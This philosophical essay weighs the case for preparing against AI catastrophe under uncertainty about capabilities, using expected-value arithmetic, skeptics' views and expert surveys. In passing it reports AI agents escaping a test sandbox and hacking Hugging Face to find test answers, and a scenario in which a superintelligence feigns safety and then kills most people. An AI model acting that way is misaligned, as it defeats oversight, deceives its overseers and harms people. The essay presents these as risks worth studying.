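# Asymmetric stakes as a case for AI safety preparation under capability uncertainty

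## Doubts about general AI and what they leave open

The asymmetric-stakes argument is a case for preparing against dangers from AI systems that may never exist. Its premise is that if the people who doubt such systems are coming are wrong, an unprepared society could suffer an irreversible catastrophe, while preparing for a danger that never arrives would be a far smaller loss. Even a modest chance that the doubters are wrong is therefore reason enough to prepare.

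General AI, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. AlphaGo Master, by contrast, can only play the board game Go, though it played so well that Ke Jie, one of the strongest human players, called it a "God of Go", as Nielsen (2025) recounts in *ASI existential risk*. A general AI could play Go and also keep a company's books, draft a contract, design a chemistry experiment and learn a trade that its makers had never thought of. Some writers prefer the term superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people in almost every domain.

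The feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with an example from "AI 2027", a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, ends poverty and appears to be safe, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people have become an obstacle. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be terrible but not existential, since the survivors could rebuild. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides treat "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk as synonyms. They use "existential" only for extinction. The wider definition, common among philosophers,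 also covers a world in which people survive but can never again decide anything that matters.

Many people who know the field well think general AI is not near. Today's leading systems rest on deep learning, a method that adjusts large networks of simple computing units to fit huge amounts of data. These systems include large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. Capability skeptics doubt that present methods, above all deep learning, will lead to general AI soon or at all. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning is a better ladder, but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon, and he still had the comparison on his slides a decade later.

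The dispute is old but reached a wide public only in autumn 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a skeptical essayist thought it odd that someone so junior could set off a political scramble. By late November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the head of AI at Meta was warning that superintelligence is arriving, and a congresswoman was calling for a ban on it.

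### Three claims that people run together

Skeptics claim that deep learning will not reach general AI, that general AI is far off, and that AI poses no great danger. These claims sound alike, and it is easy to slide from one to the next. An unusually clear example is a January 2026 comment by a reader, fergusq, on Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), a philosopher's short version of the asymmetric-stakes argument. Fergusq argued that language models lack abilities that general AI would need, such as noticing what one cannot do and then learning it efficiently, so progress in language models is no evidence that general AI is near. Fergusq put the chance of superintelligence in any given decade far below 1 percent, and concluded that present AI poses no extinction risk and that safety researchers have nothing to study, because the dangerous technology does not exist.

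Doubting that deep learning will lead to general AI is not enough to conclude that general AI is far off. One must also believe that no other method will succeed soon. When pressed, fergusq made this further claim, saying that something else entirely is necessary and is unlikely to be discovered just now. That may be right, but it is a separate forecast, and a skeptic about deep learning need not share it. Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, two of the best-known doubters, each name a route that they think is more promising. David Mathers, another commenter under Chappell's post, observed that both men often give timelines of roughly twenty years, which is well within the working life of today's students.

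The gap is wider between doubting deep learning and doubting that AI is dangerous. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI might end humanity. In the one that gets most attention, an AI pursues goals that clash with human interests and resists correction. This scenario normally presupposes general AI or superintelligence, so doubt about deep learning does count against it, at least while developers rely on deep learning. The other way is through accidents and misuse, which can happen without general AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues used a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. The system produced only a list of molecules, which is far from a means of causing human extinction, but it showed that a narrow tool can supply dangerous knowledge.

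Nielsen thinks the picture of a rogue machine has misled many skeptics, who find it implausible and so dismiss the whole risk. His own worry is the power that very capable AI would give people who want to do harm. He thinks superintelligence would raise the same problem even if it arrived decades from now, through a technique nobody has yet thought of.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the point about present systems on a smaller scale. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in a "sandbox", an environment sealed off from the internet. As Mounk describes it in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the agents got out, searched online for solutions to the test, and in the process hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport, who regards superintelligence as a fairy tale, considers the attack typical of what to fear if the AI labs continue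 on their current course: "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

People can also doubt that AI is dangerous without doubting its capabilities. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like general AI may already be here, yet he told Mounk that he would rank extinction by AI with the possibility that aliens land tomorrow.

### How four skeptics combine them

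Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objects to the idea of superintelligence. In a passage quoted in Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he denies that intelligence is a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called most of the doom scenarios preposterous, but he conceded in the subtitle that the dangers of AI are real and added that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. The subtitle of his longer essay of 23 November also distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

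Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote "AI 2027", replies that his argument needs only an everyday comparison of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human beings. The exchange doesn't settle whether this will happen. Pinker's account gives no reason for AI to stop at the human level, since people are also mechanisms with uneven talents who learn by observation. But Alexander assumes that the series will keep improving, which a capability skeptic denies.

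Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute and another capability skeptic, takes a similar view of extinction risk for a different reason. In an April 2024 interview with *El País*, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, she called the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" and complained that it draws attention away from more important things. She said that if people did build a superintelligent system, she did not believe it would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing. Her argument would still apply if her doubts about capability proved mistaken, but it does not address the risk that people would use an obedient system to kill.

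Marcus doubts deep learning at least as firmly and wants governments to step in. In an essay for Fortune (2025), he argued that predicting words is not deep comprehension, and that the "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models to improve as they grow, are regularities that may stop holding. In a 2026 conversation with Brian Greene for the World Science Festival, he said it was always obvious that more data would improve the models but would not be enough for general AI. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said general AI could still bring the revolution that language models probably never will. He expects more from other methods, and in *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling* (May 2026) he argued for neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules.

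Marcus's low opinion of present AI systems adds to his worry. He told Axios that nobody can really align them, meaning make them reliably do what people intend. Zuckerman (2025) reports a talk in which he complained that society has organised itself around a single experimental technology that copes badly with novel situations. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he says outright that AI needs substantive regulation. In October 2026, he headlined a post on his blog, *Marcus on AI*, with the news that AI agents were hitting American banks, and wondered which piece of infrastructure might be next.

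LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on deep learning, and now runs AMI Labs. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, as reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He proposed an alternative, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which is designed to build an internal representation of its surroundings and predict how they will change. Because JEPA is itself a form of deep learning, LeCun's doubt is narrower than Marcus's and applies to language models rather than to neural networks in general.

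LeCun is the calmest of the four about danger. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he blamed the Hugging Face attack on leaky, badly designed sandboxes. He gave two reasons for his calm in Seoul on 12 October, as reported by 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*: present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and AI develops gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will appear overnight. The first reason will no longer hold if his own research succeeds. The second is more durable, but gradual progress helps only if people use the time it gives them. LeCun himself made safety conditional, saying that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if proper safety standards are in place.

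### Credence and expected loss

Applying the asymmetric-stakes argument to any of these people requires knowing how sure they are. Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability, a credence. A householder who is 99.9 percent sure that her house will not burn down this year has a credence of 1 in 1,000 that it will. If the house is worth $400,000, her expected loss for the year is $400, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. A $50 smoke alarm that would save the house in half of all such fires reduces her expected loss by $200, so it is worth buying even though she is almost certain there will be no fire.

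She may also pay $500 for fire insurance, more than her expected loss, because she can spare $500 but losing the house would ruin her. Fire insurance is the usual comparison for AI safety, but it is imperfect. An insurer has records of thousands of fires, whereas nobody has a record of general AIs, so any probability estimate about them is a judgement. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduced a conversation with Pinker on 27 November by asking, among other questions, where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. An insurer also pays out after the fire, but no payment could make good an existential catastrophe, so safety work is more like a smoke alarm than insurance.

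Credences also make it easier to see how little follows from doubting deep learning. Suppose a skeptic is 95 percent sure that deep learning will not produce general AI within twenty years, and thinks that if it doesn't, some other method has a 4 percent chance of doing so in that time. Her credence in general AI within twenty years is then

5% + (95% × 4%) = 8.8%.

The figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for other figures too. If she becomes surer that deep learning will fail, only the 5 percent from deep learning shrinks, and the part from other methods grows slightly. To bring the total close to zero, she must be confident that every method will fail, including those nobody has invented yet.

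General AI would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, and the reassurances of Pinker, Mitchell and LeCun bear on how likely it is to do so. If they persuade her that general AI would end in existential catastrophe only one time in a hundred, her credence in such a catastrophe over the twenty years falls to 0.088 percent, or about 1 in 1,100. The householder bought a smoke alarm at similar odds. Any risk from the misuse of less capable systems would add to this figure.

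### Preparation and restriction

The calculation that justifies buying a smoke alarm does not justify spending $100,000 to rebuild the house in stone, which could save the householder at most $400 a year. AI policy has a similar division between preparation and restriction. Preparation covers measures that people take before anyone has established a danger, such as safety research, testing, monitoring and emergency plans. Restriction is a stronger and costlier step that puts binding limits on what AI developers may build or release. Much of the disagreement over the asymmetric-stakes argument is about which of the two its defenders are asking for.

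Two public appeals from 2023, both described by Brookings, made very different requests. In March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause "giant AI experiments", though it could not compel them to do so. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement named no measures, so a person who wanted only more research could sign it in good conscience. Chappell is similarly modest, concluding that AI risk calls for urgent investigation and precautionary measures but leaving the form of those measures to further discussion.

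Some critics who dismiss fears of AI catastrophe would still accept much of this preparation. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 essay in Persuasion, attacks a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence and calls the fear behind it a fantasy. Yet it also makes it a priority to develop independent expertise to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems. Monitoring and testing are preparation, but requiring approval before release is a restriction, because a regulator can refuse it. LeCun's safety standards would be preparation if companies adopted them by choice, and restriction if a government enforced them before release.

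## The argument, premise by premise

The householder with the smoke alarm needed four numbers: the chance of a fire, the value of her house, the share of fires in which the alarm would save it, and the alarm's price. The same calculation for AI needs a fifth, because general AI might arrive and do no great harm. Written out in full, the asymmetric-stakes argument has five premises:

1. The capability skeptics are wrong, and general AI arrives, with probability p.
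2. If general AI arrives, an existential catastrophe follows with probability q.
3. Preparation removes a fraction r of that risk.
4. The catastrophe would cause an irreversible loss, L.
5. Preparation has a bounded cost, C.

The conclusion is that preparation is worth paying for when

p × q × r × L > C.

Here p covers general AI built by any method, not only deep learning. It needs a time limit, such as twenty years, because preparation now may do little about a machine that someone builds in 2150. Next, q is the probability given the safeguards people would adopt anyway, and r is the share of the remaining risk that the extra preparation removes. Society bears C in every case, even if the skeptics are right. L includes irreversibility, which is one reason it is so large, since people recover part of what they lose in a reversible disaster.

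### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 5 percent, q is 5 percent and r is 1 percent. Value each of the 8.2 billion people now alive at $1 million, and let the preparation cost $100 billion over ten years. Then

5% × 5% × 1% × 8.2 billion = 205,000 expected lives,

which at $1 million each come to $205 billion, about twice the cost. An expected life is an average. The programme in this example has one chance in 40,000 of averting a catastrophe, and in the other 39,999 cases it averts none, which is partly why critics compare the argument with Pascal's wager.

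The break-even probability is the value of p above which a measure's expected benefit exceeds its cost. For the householder's $50 alarm, the break-even chance of a fire was 1 in 4,000. For the AI programme it is

$100 billion ÷ (5% × 1% × $8,200 trillion) ≈ 2.4%.

On these figures, someone who is 97 percent sure that general AI is not coming should still pay for the programme, and someone who is 98 percent sure should not. Other guesses about q and r, with everything else unchanged, move the break-even point a long way:

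| q (catastrophe, given general AI) | r (share of risk removed) | Expected benefit at p = 5% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $205 billion | 2.4% |
| 20% | 1% | $820 billion | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1% | $41 billion | 12.2% |
| 5% | 10% | $2,050 billion | 0.24% |
| 5% | 0.1% | $20.5 billion | 24.4% |
| 1% | 0.1% | $4.1 billion | none |

In the last row, the money would not be worth spending even if general AI were certain to come. The largest benefit in the table is 500 times the smallest, though none of the guesses is absurd. Errors in the inputs compound because the inputs are multiplied together. If p, q and r are each three times too high in the original example, the benefit falls from $205 billion to less than $8 billion.

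The loss, L, is easier to agree on than q or r, at least roughly. One million dollars a life is a low figure; the economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses about $10 million for an American life, which would make each benefit in the table ten times as large. The example also leaves out future generations. Some philosophers would include them, which would make L vastly larger, but Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on counting them.

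### Where opponents disagree

Capability skeptics dispute p, but some of their estimates are still high enough for the argument to apply. The commenter fergusq puts p well below 1 percent a decade, and so would reject the $100 billion programme on the original figures for q and r. Marcus and LeCun would find it harder to reject, because their timelines of roughly twenty years are hard to reconcile with a credence below 2.4 percent.

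Kaplan disputes only q, not p. With p at 100 percent, he would have to put the chance of catastrophe below about 1 in 820 to reject the programme, and his remark about aliens suggests that he puts it far lower. Mitchell doubts both p and q. Newport expects cyber mayhem, which in effect replaces L with a much smaller, repairable loss.

Some critics dispute r, the usefulness of preparation. Fergusq's complaint that safety researchers have nothing to study yet amounts to saying that r is close to zero. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question whether making AI safe reduces the danger. If safety work fixed the small failures that would otherwise hold developers back, they might build much more powerful systems before anything went badly wrong, and r would then be negative.

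Some opponents object mainly to C, what society gives up to prepare. It includes money, the benefits of any AI that people delay or never build, and, as Mitchell complained, the attention that other problems lose. These losses have a fairly clear limit for research and testing, but they may not for a long ban on advanced AI, because nobody knows which medicines or other inventions it would prevent.

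### Price's low bar

*Big bang, low bar*, by the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024), deals mainly with two of the five quantities, the size of a possible disaster and its probability. Price's principle is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks well-qualified people overlook this partly because it has no catchy name, unlike "correlation is not causation", which every scientist knows. He offers his title as a slogan. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* provoked him by telling readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today, and by dismissing accounts of existential risk as fearmongering. Price objected that the editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be as certain as their dismissal required, though he took no side on how dangerous AI is.

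His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed in cold weather. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned their managers six months earlier of a catastrophe with loss of life. On the day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Their managers at first recommended a delay, but overruled them after NASA officials responded with scorn, one asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. In an appendix to the official report on the disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's management put the rate of catastrophic shuttle failure at 1 launch in 100,000, while the engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

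Price admits that the comparison with AI is imperfect. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they were worried about, whereas the scientists are warning about a general AI that does not exist yet. NASA also had people whose job was to weigh such warnings, even if they did it badly, and in 2024 AI had no comparable institutions. Price considers the largest difference to be the number of people at stake, which was seven on the shuttle and is eight billion with AI.

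The standard of safety should therefore be much higher than NASA's, and he suggests commercial aviation as a guide. Airlines make roughly 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the risk people should accept from AI that threatens the whole species. In the illustrative calculation, the chance that general AI arrives and causes a catastrophe is 1 in 400, which is 25,000 times his bound.

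The airline figure shows how strict people can be when mistakes kill, but it is a weak guide to any particular number for AI. Airlines repeat nearly the same operation tens of millions of times a year, which gives enough data to measure the accident rate. A probability of catastrophe from general AI is a judgement about something that will happen once or not at all. Price replies to a similar objection that the difference is one of degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either, and decision-makers often have nothing better than rough expert estimates. That is a good reason to use such estimates, but they are still not precise enough to tell 1 in 10 million from 1 in 1 million.

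### Inductive risk and the burden of proof

Price concludes that people who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want others to take it seriously, because a mistake by the first group would be so much worse. He thinks that even the leading AI scientists who dismiss the risk should say how likely they are to be wrong and compare that with the certainty needed when the stakes are so large.

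The idea comes from the philosophy of science, where it is called inductive risk, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison, but an inspector can pass a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles on much less evidence. Rudner wanted to know how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were, before they detonated the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously asked themselves that question.

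Reducing the risk of a missed alarm, which is a failure to act against a real danger, often raises the risk of a false alarm, which is action against a danger that doesn't exist, and vice versa. In a passage that Price quotes from *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas observes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks to miss very few real ones. Criminal courts make the opposite choice and let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent, which is why the prosecution has the burden of proof.

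Both mistakes can do harm in science too. Douglas's main example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* is research on dioxin, a pollutant. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats various doses for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Counting every doubtful slide as cancer risks imposing needless rules on industry, while counting them all as healthy risks leaving the public exposed. Douglas points out that a scientist using a given test can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other, and that reducing both takes a better test, such as one with more animals. Some preparation for general AI would serve as a better test. Research into what AI systems can do should make people less likely to panic over a harmless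 system or overlook a dangerous one.

Fergusq, unlike Price, puts the burden of proof on people who claim that superintelligence may be near. He told Chappell's readers that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The two positions are compatible, because Fergusq's rule is about what to believe and Price's is about what people can safely ignore. Fergusq may be quite right that nobody has shown general AI to be near, but the possibility could still be too serious to ignore. Similarly, someone without enough evidence to believe that their house is on fire may still be too unsure to go back to sleep.

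Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used this distinction to argue against Rudner. Suppose that tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That evidence might justify giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive it. How harmful a mistake would be is therefore undefined until someone specifies an action, and Jeffrey thought that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, so the scientist must still decide how sure to be.

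The dispute continues in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, where Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that science's own standards are enough to settle when evidence suffices, and that bringing in social values invites wishful thinking. The asymmetric-stakes argument does not depend on who is right, because whether to prepare is a practical choice, and even Jeffrey lets the stakes count in practical choices. But it should adopt two of Jeffrey's points. First, high stakes are not evidence that general AI is coming, and anyone who raises p because the disaster would be terrible has counted L twice. Second, the burden of proof depends on the measure being considered, so evidence too weak to justify dropping all safety testing may be strong enough to justify rejecting a ban.

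A person also doesn't have to believe in general AI to prepare for it. Jeffrey found the same pattern of reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates admits that he is not confident of everything he has said about how people gain knowledge but insists that they do better to inquire than to give up. When Jeffrey, for amusement, assigned knowledge a value of 1,000, he found that inquiry was rational even if its chance of success was as low as 1 in 1,000. He wrote that such arguments call for commitment to a line of action, which a person can make while still doubting.

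### Chappell's one percent

A skeptic has to grant even less to accept the argument in Chappell's "The Basic Argument for AI Safety", published in January 2026. He claims that superintelligence is only a matter of time, since nothing in principle prevents it, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance that it arrives within five years. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. Even if AI never made a sudden leap in ability, people might lose power to it gradually, which weakens LeCun's second reason for calm. His last premise is that society should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. A 1 percent chance, within a decade, of a technology that people cannot be confident of surviving is enough to make the risk credible.

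The argument barely depends on the claim that superintelligence is only a matter of time, because a skeptic who rejects that claim can still grant the 1 percent. Ada Lovelace warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, might do. In an exchange with Chappell about Lovelace, Fergusq remarked that the world then waited a century for ENIAC, the first general-purpose digital computer. Chappell replied that Lovelace could have been about 99 percent sure that progress would soon hit a hurdle without contradicting anything in his argument.

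Chappell's 1 percent is p, the chance that the technology arrives. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on q, and "can't be confident that humanity would survive" is compatible with a wide range of values for q. Someone who gives humanity an 85 percent chance of surviving superintelligence is not confident, and perhaps neither is someone who gives it 95 percent. If p is 1 percent, and the loss and r are the same as in the illustrative calculation, the first person's expected benefit is $123 billion and the second's is $41 billion. Only the first should pay for the $100 billion programme, though both accept every premise Chappell lists.

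### From taking a risk seriously to acting on it

The *Challenger* case makes the step from concern to action look shorter than it usually is. The engineers' remedy was to wait for warmer weather, which would have removed most of the danger from the cold seals, so r was close to 1 and the cost, C, was a delay. If the managers had taken the risk seriously, they would have had little left to decide. Nobody has a remedy nearly as good for general AI, and the slogan "big bang, low bar" leaves out both r and C.

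Under the formula, the airline standard of a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe gives an expected loss of 820 lives, or $820 million, which is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. A programme that removed 1 percent of the risk would be worth $8.2 million, enough for a small research group. The $100 billion programme, which also removes 1 percent, breaks even only when the chance of catastrophe reaches about 1 in 820. A risk can therefore be thousands of times too small to justify a large programme and still deserve some attention. Price's own recommendation is closer to the small programme. He asks for a research community that works on both the near-term and long-term risks of AI, and he names no law or budget.

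Jones includes the missing terms. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. He estimates that the United States could justify spending 5 percent of its GDP each year to reduce the danger if it would materialise within twenty years and the spending were effective enough.

According to Chappell, his critics must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that is not negligible, and he finds both positions unreasonable. Fergusq takes a third position in his reply. He judges causes by their importance, how neglected they are and whether more effort would help. He thinks AI safety fails the last two tests even if superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving within a decade, because companies, universities and governments already work on it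 and, in his view, can achieve little so far. In terms of the formula, he could accept p, q and L and still say that another dollar would not reduce the risk. Chappell answered that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment.

Doubt about r can be treated like doubt about p. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure the $100 billion programme would achieve nothing, and thinks it would otherwise remove 5 percent of the risk. Her expected r is 0.5 percent. With p and q at 5 percent, the expected benefit is $102.5 billion, slightly more than the cost, so she should pay for the programme even though she thinks it will probably fail. This conclusion holds only if the programme would do no harm when it fails to help. If she thinks it is as likely to add 5 percent to the risk as to remove 5 percent, her expected r is zero, and no value of p or L can make the programme worth funding.

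## How likely it is that the skeptics are wrong

A capability skeptic can doubt her own argument, just as she can doubt that a safety programme will work. Suppose her argument gives general AI only a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving within twenty years, by any method, and she is 90 percent sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, she would put the chance at 20 percent. Her credence in general AI within twenty years should then be

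(90% × 0.01%) + (10% × 20%) ≈ 2%,

which is two hundred times the figure her argument gave. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she has made a mistake.

The general rule comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. If X is the event and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one in a billion chance has calculated only P(X|A). Many writers call the chance that the argument or theory behind an estimate is mistaken "model uncertainty", though Ord and colleagues prefer to divide it into errors of theory, modelling and calculation.

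Such errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that found wrong doses at a rate of about 1 to 2 percent. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists put the risk that it would convert the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the about 30 steps in their argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3 percent chance of containing one, which is over a million times the risk they had calculated.

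The safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider did contain a mistake. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would survive to observe the opposite result. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this when the collider had been running for five years. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake did no harm, but the people running the collider could not have known that beforehand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The paper objects that the chance of such a low figure being wrong is far larger than the figure itself.

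Arguments about the future of AI are much less rigorous than arguments in physics. Fergusq's argument has three steps: general AI needs certain abilities, language models lack them and will not acquire them, and nobody will soon find another method that supplies them. Someone who is 95 percent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be about 86 percent sure of all three. If she, like the first skeptic, would put the chance at 20 percent if the argument failed, her p is about 2.9 percent. That is above the 2.4 percent break-even probability for the illustrative $100 billion programme, while the first skeptic's 2 percent is just below it.

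Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about an argument could lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, but they argue that a very small probability has hardly any room to fall. The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates, so an enthusiast whose argument gives general AI a 99.99 percent chance of arriving within twenty years should also move towards a more moderate estimate.

One possible objection is that the method would also justify worrying about dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that this will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the possibilities cancel out. General AI is different because companies are spending vast sums trying to build it. Still, a skeptic needs some basis for her P(X|not A). If the first skeptic lowered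 hers from 20 percent to 0.1 percent, her p would fall to about 1 in 5,000. P(X|not A) represents what she would believe about general AI if she had never thought of her argument, and she could estimate it from the beliefs of other people who know the field.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This is at least as demanding as general AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of it:

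| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI research venues. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

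The answers depend heavily on the wording. When AI Impacts asked the 2024 respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey are not sure what explains the gap. But even the answers about occupations leave a substantial chance of an early arrival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents in the 2023 round gave full automation of all occupations a 10 percent chance by 2037. That chance is four times the break-even probability, and the date is within twenty years.

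People with high expectations of AI may have been more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates, but they could not compare the opinions of those who replied with the opinions of those who didn't. Even if everyone who ignored the 2024 survey thought high-level machine intelligence had no chance of arriving by 2042, the average estimate among all those invited would still be about 5 percent. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because they now publish less at these venues, and this biases the sample in the other direction.

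The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It asks them for specific, measurable predictions and checks the results over time, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. It defines general AI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts' credence in general AI by 2050, a little beyond the twenty-year limit, is therefore roughly half of 80 percent, or 40 percent.

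Many researchers who expect general AI soon share the skeptics' doubts about present methods. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Of these, 52.4 percent thought general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4 percent thought present methods were enough. Only 3.9 percent thought general AI was impossible, and 66 percent thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 must therefore have thought both that a breakthrough was needed and that general AI was here or would arrive within five years. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it shows that some researchers doubt present methods without concluding that general AI is far off.

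A skeptic could reasonably suspect that the whole field shares a mistake, since people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. If she adopts the panel's 40 percent as her P(X|not A), her p rises from 2 percent to 4 percent. If she discounts it to 10 percent because of the field's enthusiasm, her p falls to 1 percent. The surveys are therefore a reason for her to take general AI seriously, but she can't tell from them whether her p is above or below the break-even probability.

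### How earlier forecasts turned out

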